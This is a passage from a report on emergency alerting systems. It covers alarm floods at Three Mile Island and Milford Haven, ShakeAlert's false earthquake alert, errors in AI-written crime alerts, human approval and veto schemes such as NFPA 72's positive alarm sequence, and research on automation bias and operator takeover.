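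The benefit of raising the threshold depends heavily on how often forecasters can be confident. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and a mildly intolerant public, a threshold of about 30 percent cuts average costs by more than half if confident forecasts are common. If they are rare and the public is very intolerant, the saving is under 5 percent, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can rarely issue. Many disasters are closer to the second case. All these results assume a link between false warnings and compliance, and Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the real relationship is poorly understood.

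Stephenson gives a reason to lower the threshold instead. An authority may care more about avoiding a catastrophic loss than about reducing the average loss. In the freezing-days example, a false alarm rate of 8 percent gives the lowest average loss, but a rate of 23 percent best limits losses in the worst months. This shift towards more warnings grows as events become rarer. But Stephenson assumes that people act on every warning, so the calculation leaves out the effect that worried Roulston and Smith.

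Neither paper settles where to set the threshold for a rare disaster when the public's patience is limited. An authority can partly avoid the problem by giving a less demanding instruction first. Asking people to pack a bag and fill the car is far less disruptive than asking them to leave, so the same rule justifies it at a lower probability of disaster, and a false alert probably does less harm.

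### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

The calculations above treat each alarm as if it arrived alone, but in a real accident, one fault can disturb hundreds of measurements within minutes. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes, so this definition also uses hysteresis.

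On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. As designed, the reactor shut down within seconds and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve should have closed after 13 seconds but stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes, letting out the water that cooled the core. A light on the panel showed that the power used to open the valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut.

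More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission on the accident found that the plant had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, an operator, later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. At least one alarm was a clear sign of the real problem, a leak. It signalled high water in the sump of the containment building eleven minutes into the accident, but the crew didn't recognise what it meant.

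The crew was also used to alarms. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 lit in the control room. One emergency procedure gave a temperature of 200°F in the relief valve's drain pipe as a sign that the valve was open, but the pipe normally ran hot because of a small leak, and the supervisor on duty remembered earlier readings of just over 200°F. Everyday readings were so close to the limit that exceeding it was no longer a useful sign of an open valve. During the accident the temperature reached 285°F, and he put it down to leftover heat.

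As well as faulting the alarms, the President's Commission found the operators' training greatly deficient and their procedures confusing. The panel showed the pressure and temperature of the coolant but did not directly indicate that this combination meant the water was turning to steam. Suppressing unimportant alarms would have helped the crew concentrate, but it wouldn't have given them that information.

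The confusion delayed news of the emergency from reaching anyone outside the plant. The crew declared a site emergency shortly before 7 a.m., almost three hours after the pumps stopped. At 7:20 a radiation monitor high in the containment building set off an alarm. Control room staff took this to mean about 800 rem per hour inside the building, an extremely dangerous level, and four minutes later the station manager declared a general emergency. Radiation readings had been rising for some time, so the alarm was not the only reason, but it was much easier to interpret than the hundred or so alarms at the start.

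In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the official investigation. Liquid was flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve had shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, concludes that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises the displays, which gave no overview of the process, and the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

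AI software could easily process an alarm flood of 275 alarms in 11 minutes, but false indications could still lead it to the wrong conclusion. The valve at Milford Haven appeared open when it was shut, and the one at Three Mile Island appeared shut when it was open. A program with only those indications would have started with the same false information as the operators. It might have detected sooner that the other readings didn't fit, though neither accident can show whether it would have.

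### Limits on the number of alarms

Two documents set the usual standards for alarm systems in industry. Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) is a guide first published in 1999, and its fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 is a standard that the International Society of Automation published in 2009 and revised in 2016. IChemE's definition of an alarm flood draws on both. Emerson, which makes control systems, gives typical limits for each operator, based largely on EEMUA's.

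| Measure | Target | Act if |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | under 288 | over 432 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | over 3 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | under 1% | over 5% |
| Time in flood | under 1% | over 5% |

ABB, another maker, gives stricter limits in its summary of EEMUA's guide, with less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The daily average is the least useful of these measures in an emergency. The Milford Haven refinery would have met the daily target of 288 if its 275 alarms had been the only ones that day.

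These limits are for trained operators at industrial plants. A duty officer at an alerting authority may be watching several hazards while answering the telephone, so a suitable limit for that officer could well be lower.

### Prioritising, grouping and suppressing alarms

By IChemE's definition, an alarm involves a problem that requires the operator to act, so a signal that needs no action should go into a log instead. This alone could remove many alarms, since *Optimization paper production through digitalization by developing an assistance system* (2022) reports that sometimes half of all alarms mean nothing to the operator.

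EEMUA recommends giving 5 percent of alarms high priority, 15 percent medium and 80 percent low. The 2021 review *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* cites an analysis of oil refineries that supports the same proportions. Prioritising gives limited help in a flood, however. If the alarms at Milford Haven had followed this split, about 14 of the 275 would have been high priority, and 14 alarms in 11 minutes would still have been a flood.

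An alarm's priority can also determine when people learn of a problem. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a physics laboratory where critical alarms go to a coordinator's phone immediately, day or night, while non-critical ones that occur at night wait until business hours. This lets people sleep, but nobody will receive a critical alarm overnight if someone has classified it as non-critical.

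Grouping combines alarms that probably have the same cause. If a pump fails, for example, the operator sees one line for the pump instead of separate alarms for low flow, low pressure and high temperature. Software can find these groups by looking for sequences that recur in old alarm records. A simpler method is to show which alarm came first, which is often a good clue to the cause. However, a slow sensor may report the original fault after its consequences.

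Suppression hides alarms from the operator. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a guide for engineers, lists several methods. The system can hide a "high" alarm once the "very high" alarm for the same measurement is active, which removes almost no information. It can hide alarms from equipment that is out of service, or alarms that are normal in a certain state, such as low flow through a pump that is switched off. Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which silences it for a while.

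Hiding routine alarms is dangerous because an alarm that is routine in one situation may be vital in another. After a reactor shuts down, many alarms are normal, and a designer might have the system hide them for the first half hour. At Three Mile Island, such a rule would have hidden the alarm for high water in the sump 11 minutes into the accident, if that alarm had been among those it covered. The designer would probably have tested the rule on ordinary shutdowns, where it would have worked.

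At Three Mile Island, valves that should have let emergency water into the steam generators were closed. Two lights on the panel showed this, but a yellow maintenance tag accidentally covered one and nobody noticed the other. An operator found and opened the valves eight minutes into the accident. The delay added to the confusion but made no significant difference to the outcome.

Designers can make alarm suppression less dangerous by keeping hidden alarms in a list that operators can open, and by making every suppression expire. They can also replay records of past accidents through the suppression rules to see which alarms they would have hidden. An alarm that is the entry condition for an emergency procedure, or that should lead someone to consider a public warning, is a poor candidate for suppression however often it is false. If it is false too often to be useful, improving the threshold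 or adding a second independent detector is safer than suppressing it.

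## Warnings sent without human approval

Earthquake early warning systems issue alerts automatically because waiting for anyone's decision would use up all the time people have to act. A duty officer who waits for a second river gauge reading before issuing a flood warning uses up only some of that time. One of the best documented earthquake systems is ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington. In December 2025 it sent alerts telling people across northern California to take cover from an earthquake that hadn't happened.

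### Why nobody has time to check

Earthquake early warning systems detect a quake that has already begun and try to alert people before the strong shaking arrives. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains that the fastest waves, P-waves, travel at about 6 km (3.7 miles) per second and usually do little harm. The more damaging S-waves follow at roughly 3.5 km per second, and a digital message travels far faster than either.

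Suppose an earthquake starts 100 km from a city. If the system publishes a warning after five seconds and phones receive it three seconds later, people have about 20 seconds before the S-waves arrive. In a town 20 km from the source, the S-waves arrive after about six seconds, before the warning does.

Each second a person spent checking the warning would widen this unwarned zone by about 3.5 km in every direction. A 30-second review would extend it to about 130 km from the source, where only very large earthquakes shake the ground strongly. People also need 5 to 15 seconds to "drop, cover and hold on", the action recommended in most cases, according to an estimate cited in *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025).

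### From ground motion to a phone

About 1,400 seismic stations send data to ShakeAlert's four processing centres. An algorithm called EPIC almost always detects the earthquake first, and it needs P-waves at four or more stations to estimate the location and magnitude. For shallow earthquakes in areas with many stations, the first message usually goes out four to six seconds after the earthquake starts.

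A large earthquake is still growing at that point, because the fault can take a minute or more to finish breaking. EPIC uses only the first four or five seconds of P-waves from each station, so it can't measure the largest earthquakes. A second algorithm, FinDer, tracks the strongest shaking recorded so far and estimates the length of the break. A third uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved, but its estimate is used only if it is at least magnitude 7. The software combines these results and updates the magnitude as more data arrive.

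It then uses the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale to predict the shaking at each place. Unlike magnitude, which describes the size of the earthquake, intensity refers to its effects at a particular location. At MMI 3 ("weak"), a few people in tall buildings may notice the shaking. At MMI 6 ("strong"), damage becomes a concern.

Finally, ShakeAlert publishes a message, and separate delivery partners send the warnings to the public. McGuire and colleagues give these thresholds:

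| Delivery partner | Minimum magnitude | Area warned |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA), the US government's phone warnings | 5.0 | MMI 4 and above |
| MyShake, an app from the University of California, Berkeley | 4.5 | MMI 3 and above |
| Google's "Be Aware" notification, which is silent | 4.5 | MMI 3 and above |
| Google's "Take Action" notification, which is loud | 4.5 | MMI 5 and above |

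Some phones receive ShakeAlert messages over the internet within a second, and the MyShake app takes two to five seconds. In a 2019 test, Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) took from four seconds to tens of seconds. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) reports that WEA messages often arrived after the shaking had started.

Nobody approves these messages before they go out. The human decisions came earlier, when USGS and the three states' emergency agencies set minimum thresholds and the delivery partners chose their own within those limits. These choices remain open to review. McGuire and colleagues calculate, for example, that the minimum magnitude could rise to about 5.5 without weakening the warnings for large earthquakes.

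The designers also had to choose whether the first estimate should err high or low. In July 2019, a magnitude-7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, California. ShakeAlert underestimated it, partly because of delayed data, and nobody where the shaking was worst could have received a usable warning. The designers then gave more weight to the stations with the longest recordings. Estimates now grow faster in a large earthquake, but in tests they tend to peak too high.

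To limit the resulting unnecessary warnings, the designers added an "Alert Pause", which works rather like a very short review. For the first five seconds after the first message, warnings can't reach beyond 100 km from the earthquake, so the pause delays them only for people far enough away to wait. In May 2023, the first magnitude estimate for an earthquake at Prattville, California, was 6.4, but it fell to 5.5 within five seconds. The pause kept an unnecessary emergency message from going to Sacramento.

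### The false alert of 4 December 2025

At 8:07:09 a.m. Pacific time, ShakeAlert published a message about a magnitude-5.9 earthquake east of Carson City, Nevada. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025) lists predicted S-wave arrival times of about 7 seconds for Carson City and about 12 seconds for Reno. People as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles from the supposed source, received phone alerts with instructions to take cover.

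USGS staff first said that at least four stations had detected ground motion. Their explanation changed after an investigation. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), published on 13 January, the software misread data from five seismometers near the state border:

- Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres.
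- A fourth seismometer had malfunctioned.
- The fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise, which is common but rarely strong enough to matter.

The rule requiring four stations should protect against a single broken instrument. It failed here because three of the five false readings had the same cause. Counting those three stations as one source would have left the software with only three sources, one fewer than it needed. Two detectors that share a fault are little better than one, and this shared fault occurred in a network of well over a thousand.

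A second safeguard should have rejected the bad data. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) includes early findings from Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, and Angie Lux, who works on early warning at Berkeley. Rowe said a faulty power system at one station had played a role. Lux said the fault had caused transmission problems and the system should have discarded the data. USGS acknowledges that its software controls against such signals "proved insufficient", but doesn't identify which ones failed. The Alert Pause didn't help either, because the magnitude estimate stayed at 5.9 from the first message to the last.

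USGS doesn't state in its account exactly when it cancelled the warning, but Fang (2025) reported that it did so "several minutes later". Five minutes after the first message, ShakeAlert automatically produced a summary of the event, in which the fields for the earthquake's location in the separate national catalogue were empty. Those fields were filled in when ShakeAlert produced a summary equally quickly for a real earthquake in June 2026. USGS might therefore have been able to use a missing catalogue entry to trigger a cancellation, or at least to call someone to look.

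Even a cancellation after one minute would have come too late to stop people from taking cover, but it could have prevented later consequences. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* notes that at least one television station reported the earthquake as real. Berkeley's seismologists posted their own statement about the false alert at 9:55 a.m., almost two hours after the alert went out.

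Staff temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert, which reduced the risk of a repeat but left the system with less information about real earthquakes there. In January, USGS was still working on changes to how the software recognises false triggers. Five members of Congress (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025) had asked about the cause and about which safeguards check unusual readings before a warning goes out. The January account covers the cause much more fully than the safeguards.

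The AI Incident Database lists this false alert as *Incident 1303*, but ShakeAlert's main algorithms use seismological formulas rather than a general-purpose AI model, so the case is better evidence about automatically issued alerts and shared faults than about AI.

### How often ShakeAlert is wrong

*Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers October 2019 to September 2023. In that period, ShakeAlert produced 95 events with an estimated magnitude of 4.5 or more, and 94 of them were real earthquakes. The exception presumably didn't reach the public, since USGS calls the December 2025 warning its first completely false one.

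That December, MyShake's operators said the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019. The one false alert amounts to about 0.6 percent of that total. That is a good record, but one case is too few to establish a rate, and the true rate could be several times higher.

The results depend heavily on what counts as an error. Lux and colleagues classed seven of the 95 events as "false" because no catalogued earthquake matched them within 100 km and 30 seconds, although six were real earthquakes that the software had mislocated. A warning with the wrong location may still be useful to someone deciding whether to get under a table. Under the same definition, a warning about a real earthquake too weak to feel isn't false, but the person who receives it may well think it is.

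Missed earthquakes are more common than alerts for earthquakes that never happened. For the same period, the Congressional Research Service counts 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes. ShakeAlert mislocated seven of the missed earthquakes and underestimated the other five. Many were offshore or at the edge of the network, where stations are sparse. When a magnitude-7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, the first magnitude estimate took 15 seconds and was only 5.6, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*.

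*The Government's Earthquake Warning System Has a 30% Accuracy Rate* (Phelan, 2026) describes a USGS study in which a machine-learning model used fibre-optic cables to identify earthquakes of magnitude 5.4 or more from their first four seconds. It reports a success rate of 79 percent for the new method and a "precision" of 30 percent for ShakeAlert. The headline is misleading because precision is normally the share of positive results that are correct. The figure doesn't mean that 70 percent of ShakeAlert's warnings concern earthquakes that never happened, since a magnitude 5.0 earthquake that the software labels 5.5 would also lower the precision.

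### Willits, June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a magnitude-5.6 earthquake struck near Willits in northern California. Well over a million people received warnings, including some more than 180 miles away in Reno. In *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, Palma quotes Rowe as saying that the initial estimate was too high.

According to USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2026), the first magnitude estimate at Willits came after 5.5 seconds and was 5.7, which was almost right. The estimate rose to 6.1 at 16.9 seconds and ended at 5.8. The Alert Pause had finished about six seconds before the peak, so it couldn't limit the area warned. The pause works if estimates improve during the first five seconds, as they did at Prattville, but at Willits the later estimate was less accurate.

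California's governor announced that more than a million people had received advance notice. Judging by the log, the people who most needed a warning got little or none. Willits, where the predicted shaking was strong, had about zero seconds between the message and the S-waves, and Ukiah had about two. These figures exclude the time taken to deliver the message to phones, which would have used up Ukiah's two seconds. Santa Rosa had about 26 seconds, but its predicted shaking was only light.

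Warnings are more useful in larger earthquakes, because strong shaking extends farther from the source. In the magnitude-6.4 Ferndale earthquake of 2022, some places with severe shaking had up to 12 seconds of warning, although others had none.

Rowe told Palma that she would rather receive a warning and feel nothing than miss an important one. Robert de Groot of USGS called unnecessary warnings good practice for a major earthquake. Both views are reasonable when the instruction takes a few seconds to follow. But neither scientist offered evidence that people will keep responding, and McGuire and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of too many earthquake warnings are not yet well understood.

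### Japan's network and Google's phones

The Japan Meteorological Agency has sent automatic earthquake warnings to the public since 2007. It requires at least two stations to detect an earthquake before it warns the public, but some businesses and apps use forecasts based on a single station. In August 2016, electrical noise at one station led to a forecast of a magnitude-9 earthquake in Tokyo Bay. Some trains stopped, but the agency did not warn the general public. In January 2018, two small earthquakes far apart happened at almost the same time. The software treated them as one large earthquake, and the agency warned the Tokyo region by mistake. All the instruments had worked correctly, so more instruments might not have prevented the error.

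Google sends ShakeAlert's warnings to Android phones on the American West Coast. Elsewhere it can detect earthquakes through the phones' own motion sensors. *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (Boone and Rodriguez, 2026) notes that this can provide warnings in countries that have no system of their own, such as Venezuela.

On 6 February 2023, a magnitude-7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye just after four in the morning. Google's system estimated a magnitude between 4.5 and 4.9. The company acknowledged in 2025 that the system sent only 469 "Take Action" warnings, although about ten million people were close enough to need one. About half a million people received the quieter "Be Aware" notification, which wouldn't have woken most of them. The system detected the earthquake and issued warnings automatically, as designed, but it sent the wrong kind of warning because its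 magnitude estimate was too low.

Google later revised its algorithm and ran it on the data from the same earthquake. The revised algorithm would have sent ten million "Take Action" warnings and 67 million "Be Aware" ones. The result is encouraging, but engineers had designed the revision with that failure in mind, so it is weaker evidence of how the system will handle the next large earthquake.

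### CrimeRadar and Citizen

Some apps now use AI to write incident alerts and send them automatically, although these alerts don't have to go out within seconds. CrimeRadar turns police and fire radio into written reports, and Citizen sends alerts about crime and other incidents nearby. Both are private companies, not official alerting authorities, and they mainly report incidents rather than tell people what to do.

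On 10 April 2026, CrimeRadar mistakenly reported a shooting at Mount Vernon Elementary School in Missouri. Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message, terrifying parents and kids* gives CrimeRadar's explanation that its software had transcribed "show me out at" as "shooting at". Officers use the first phrase to tell a dispatcher where they are. The school district began following its plan for a shooting, so the alert had much the same effect as an official warning even though it contained no instruction.

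A false earthquake reading like ShakeAlert's may look odd next to data from other stations, but "shooting at" followed by the name of a school is an ordinary phrase. Another program that summarised the transcript would have no basis for flagging it. To catch the error, someone would have to listen to the recording again or telephone the dispatcher.

CrimeRadar apologised and said its system had corrected the alert and stopped distributing it once users reported the mistake. The company also said it had updated its audio processing and strengthened its checks on incidents involving schools and firearms. It didn't say whether a person now approves such alerts or how often the new checks fail.

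Officials had reported similar mistakes before. According to KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting*, CrimeRadar falsely reported that a teenager had been shot in Columbia, Missouri. The alert attributed the news to dispatchers in three counties, none of them responsible for Columbia, and also mentioned a "Genevieve County", which doesn't exist. Checking the alert against a list of counties and their dispatch areas would probably have caught the error. Athol Daily News cites a BBC report of a "man down" alert in Bend, Oregon, about an officer who was actually attending a charity event called "Shop with a Cop".

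In Frederick, Colorado, an AI-powered app reported a fire in a commercial building after misinterpreting radio traffic from a training exercise. Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO* describes how someone in the building corrected the report on Facebook. A perfect transcription wouldn't have prevented the error without some indication that the firefighters were practising, because they really had talked about a fire.

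CrimeRadar told the Athol paper that users value the app for peace of mind and for helping them avoid places where incidents are happening. The app also displays a disclaimer that the text is AI-generated and that users should verify it with official sources, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents*. But the disclaimer appears above the summary after a user opens the alert, so a parent who sees only the notification may never read it.

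The evidence about Citizen comes from three unnamed sources cited in 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review*. They said the AI wrote alerts and sent them before anyone had reviewed them. In one alert, "motor vehicle accident" became "murder vehicle accident". Others revealed people's names and licence plates. Staff then added context or removed private information, but users had already received the first version.

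None of these reports gives the total number of alerts, so they don't establish an error rate for either app. Mistakes are also more likely to make the news than correct alerts. Still, the companies have a much weaker case than USGS for skipping human approval. In many incidents, a reviewer could spend half a minute listening to the recording without making the alert useless. A real attack nearby might be an exception, but then the police or the school would be better able to tell people whether to run, hide or stay away.

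### When automatic issue is defensible

The best justification for issuing a warning automatically is that a human check would take longer than the time available. An alerting authority can test whether this applies by measuring both times. If a flood will arrive in three hours and an officer can check the gauges in five minutes, the authority has little reason to skip the check. If the officer is often unreachable at night, the authority has a staffing problem, though an automatic warning may still be better than none. The time available can also differ between people in the same emergency, which is why the Alert Pause warns those near an earthquake first.

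The instruction should also take little time or effort to follow and do little harm if it proves unnecessary. If a million people spend a minute under a table, they lose about 17,000 hours between them, whereas evacuating for a day would take 24 million hours and some people may be hurt on the way. By the cost-loss rule, an instruction to take cover is therefore justified at a far lower probability than an instruction to evacuate. Automatic actions by machines should also have separate thresholds, because stopping a factory may cause much more disruption than opening the doors of a fire station.

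A rule that requires several sensors to agree needs to count independent sources. If an AI system listens to police radio, three reports based on the same transcript count as one source. A useful test before launch is to disable or corrupt each shared component in turn and see whether the system would still issue a warning.

The operator should know the system's error rate before it gives up human approval, and should publish that rate with clear definitions. A single figure isn't enough, because the public needs to know how many warnings concerned no hazard, how many real hazards the system missed, and how many warnings arrived too late. ShakeAlert comes reasonably close, since USGS publishes a summary of each significant detection and staff review those estimated at magnitude 4.0 or more. A vendor's statement that it has improved its verification doesn't replace such a record.

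The operator needs a fast way to cancel a warning, and the cancellation should reach everyone who received the original. A correction on a website or social media will miss many of them. Some people may already be following the instructions, so the cancellation should also state whether it is safe to stop. The software can check for signs of an error, such as no confirmed earthquake after a minute or two, but someone should be on duty to handle errors it misses.

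## Approval, veto and takeover by human operators

If there is time to check a warning, the alerting authority has to decide who checks it and what happens if that person doesn't respond. It also has to find out whether that person can do the job, because an officer who approves every message delays warnings without making them more accurate.

### Four arrangements and how they fail

Approval by one person is the simplest arrangement. A duty officer checks the proposed warning against the evidence and sends it. This is quick when the officer is at the desk, and everyone knows who made the decision. But the officer may not respond, or may be too afraid of a false alert to act, and nobody catches the officer's mistakes. In January 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real missile attack and sent a warning to phones across the state. The software asked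 him to confirm, and he did. The Federal Communications Commission's report found that other officers on the shift had understood it was a drill.

Hawaii's agency then began to require two officers for each alert, which would probably have prevented that mistake. But requiring two approvals makes missed or late alerts more likely. If each of two officials answers the phone at night 95 percent of the time, both answer only about 90 percent of the time.

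Two people looking at the same screen may make the same error. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) gave volunteers a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss problems the aid hadn't reported and to follow its wrong instructions. A second officer is more useful if they consult a different source, such as by telephoning the dam while the first officer reads the gauge. The authority can also let one officer proceed alone if the other hasn't answered within a few minutes.

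With a time-limited veto, a warning still goes out if no operator responds, but an operator who is present may cancel a real one. When a hazard is rare, almost all alarms are false, so cancelling is nearly always right and can become a habit. The time limit may also be too short for the operator to check the alarm, leaving them to guess.

Officials can also delegate their authority in advance for stated conditions, such as a river gauge above 4 metres and rising. Software can check the conditions and issue the warning automatically, or a duty officer can check them and issue it at 3 a.m. without first finding the mayor. The conditions may be met when there is no hazard, as in December 2025, when faulty data satisfied ShakeAlert's four-station rule. They may also narrowly miss a real emergency, such as a levee breaking with the river at 3.9 metres.

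An officer with delegated authority may still telephone a superior out of caution, and lose the time that the delegation was meant to save. Officials should state in writing that the officer doesn't need to consult anyone. They should also set the delegation to expire after about a year, because its conditions can become outdated, for example when a new housing estate goes up on the flood plain.

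### The positive alarm sequence

The American fire alarm code, NFPA 72, includes a time-limited veto called the positive alarm sequence. A building that uses it briefly delays the general alarm after a single detector trips. The table follows the wording that the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA, 2020) prepared for the code's 2022 edition.

| Stage | What trained staff must do to prevent the general alarm | What triggers it early |
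|---|---|---|
| First 15 seconds | Acknowledge the signal at the control panel | Any device outside the sequence |
| Up to 180 seconds more | Investigate, and reset the system if there is no fire | A second detector in the sequence, or any device outside it |

If staff miss either deadline, the alarm sounds automatically. People in the building may therefore hear no alarm for up to 195 seconds after a single detector trips.

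These figures appear to be current. NFPA's *National Fire Alarm and Signaling Code* (2025), the latest edition, still defines the sequence as one that ends in an alarm unless someone resets the system. Security Sales & Integration's *Fireside Chat* (2025), a column on what changed in that edition, lists no changes to the sequence. The same limits were in force by 2012, when the U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Alarms & Detection* described them.

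The system uses the first 15 seconds to confirm that someone is at the panel before it allows a longer delay. After that, the alarm sounds if no one acts or if there is further evidence of a fire. Only a deliberate reset prevents it. The remaining risk is that a guard resets the system without checking for a fire, which is tempting if the same detector trips every week. In a tall building, a guard who does check may need most of the three-minute delay to reach the right floor.

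People sometimes confuse this sequence with the "presignal" feature, a form of human approval. As Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *An overview of fire alarm notification strategies* explains, a presignal alarm first sounds only in a place such as a control room, and the occupants hear nothing until someone there starts the general alarm by hand. The U.S. Fire Administration notes that relying on a person may make presignal systems undesirable, so these systems require special approval from the code official.

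The positive alarm sequence also needs official approval and suits only buildings with trained staff on hand. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer, the risk of the delay could outweigh the benefit unless the building has other protection, such as sprinklers and fire-resistant construction. The magazine also warns against combining delays, because some smoke detectors wait up to a minute to check whether smoke persists, and that extra minute would bring the total to more than four minutes.

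California doesn't allow the sequence for smoke detectors in patient rooms in certain care buildings, according to the state's amendments in Corada's *2025 California Standards for Accessible Design Guide* (2025). In Britain, guidance from the Fire Industry Association recommends limiting the investigation to six minutes, and activating a manual call point ends it immediately. Some British systems drop the delay at night and evacuate the building on a single trigger. Alerting authorities could also use different procedures by day and at night. An office with three people on duty by day and one on call at night has good reason to require approval by day and use a veto at night.

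### When a check is worth the delay

The following model is this report's own illustration, not a published result. It assumes that a system has proposed a warning that is worth sending under the cost-loss rule, and asks whether a person should check it first. A check is worth making when:

(1 − p)rF > p(hd + mM)

Here p is the probability that the hazard is real, r is the share of false alerts that the check stops, and F is the loss from a false alert. The delay lasts d minutes and causes a loss of h per minute. The checker wrongly blocks a share m of real alerts, and each of those mistakes causes a loss of M. The left side is the expected loss avoided by stopping false alerts, and the right side is the expected loss from delaying or blocking real ones.

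Suppose that p = 0.3, r = 0.9, F = 10, m = 0.02 and M = 100.

| | Slow hazard | Fast hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per minute of delay (h) | 0.05 | 20 |
| Length of the check (d) | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Expected saving | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Expected loss | 0.675 | 6.6 |
| Better choice | Check | Send |

With these numbers, the check does as much harm as good when h × d is 19. The officer reaches that point after more than six hours for the slow hazard and after 57 seconds for the fast one.

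If a second independent detector raises p to 0.91, the expected saving falls to about 0.8 and the expected loss rises to about 2.0, so sending the warning at once is better even for the slow hazard. This supports the fire code's rule that a second detector ends the investigation.

In the model, a second approver is less useful than the first. Suppose a second officer is as good as the first, makes independent mistakes and takes another five minutes. Together they stop 99 percent of false alerts instead of 90, which reduces harm by a further 0.63 in the slow case. But they also block almost 4 percent of real alerts instead of 2, and these blocked alerts and the extra delay increase it by about 0.66. The second officer therefore does slightly more harm than good, and would do more harm if both tended to overlook the same false alerts.

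M matters most in a disaster. If M, the loss from blocking a real alert, is 10,000 instead of 100, the expected loss in the slow case rises to about 60, and the check is worth making only if the officer blocks fewer than about 1 in 500 real alerts. For a dam failure, an authority should worry more about an officer wrongly deciding that the alarm is false than about the five-minute delay.

Few alerting offices are likely to know their own r and m. They could estimate both by giving officers realistic test cases, some of them false. Checking also has a benefit that the model leaves out. An officer can correct errors, such as a wrong road name, in a warning that was going out anyway.

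### People who mostly watch

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators struggle in this role. She argued that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but leave operators the parts they don't know how to automate. The operators then have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

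Monitoring is difficult because attention fades. Bainbridge cited earlier research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for much more than half an hour. Operators also can't check every decision of a computer that was installed because it decides faster and uses more information than they do, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

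Taking over is difficult because the operator lacks practice and an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In an automated plant, an operator may have to take over without that preparation, generally because something unusual has gone wrong.

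Much of the measured evidence on takeover comes from driving simulators. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car at 70 miles per hour and asked them at intervals, when there was no danger, to take back control. They typically took about four and a half seconds, or six if they had been reading, but the slowest response took more than 25 seconds. Drivers take longer to steer steadily again than to touch the controls. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to do so.

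These driving times don't transfer directly to duty officers. The officer's task is harder in one way, because a driver can see the road, while an officer woken by a flood alarm has to work out what is happening from gauges, maps and telephone calls. Designers should therefore time officers who start at night with no information, and make the veto period long enough for the slower ones rather than the average.

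Skills also weaken when people don't use them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. The result is still worrying because these doctors were practising constantly, while an emergency manager may order one evacuation in several years.

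Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because operators rarely get to practise. She suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or using simulators where that isn't possible. In an opinion piece, *Keeping humans in the loop*, Kates and Martuscello argue similarly that emergency managers must understand how their AI systems can fail and remain able to do the work manually. Officers could follow this advice by drawing the warning area and writing the message themselves on some quiet days, then comparing the results with the software's.

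### Checking a machine's advice

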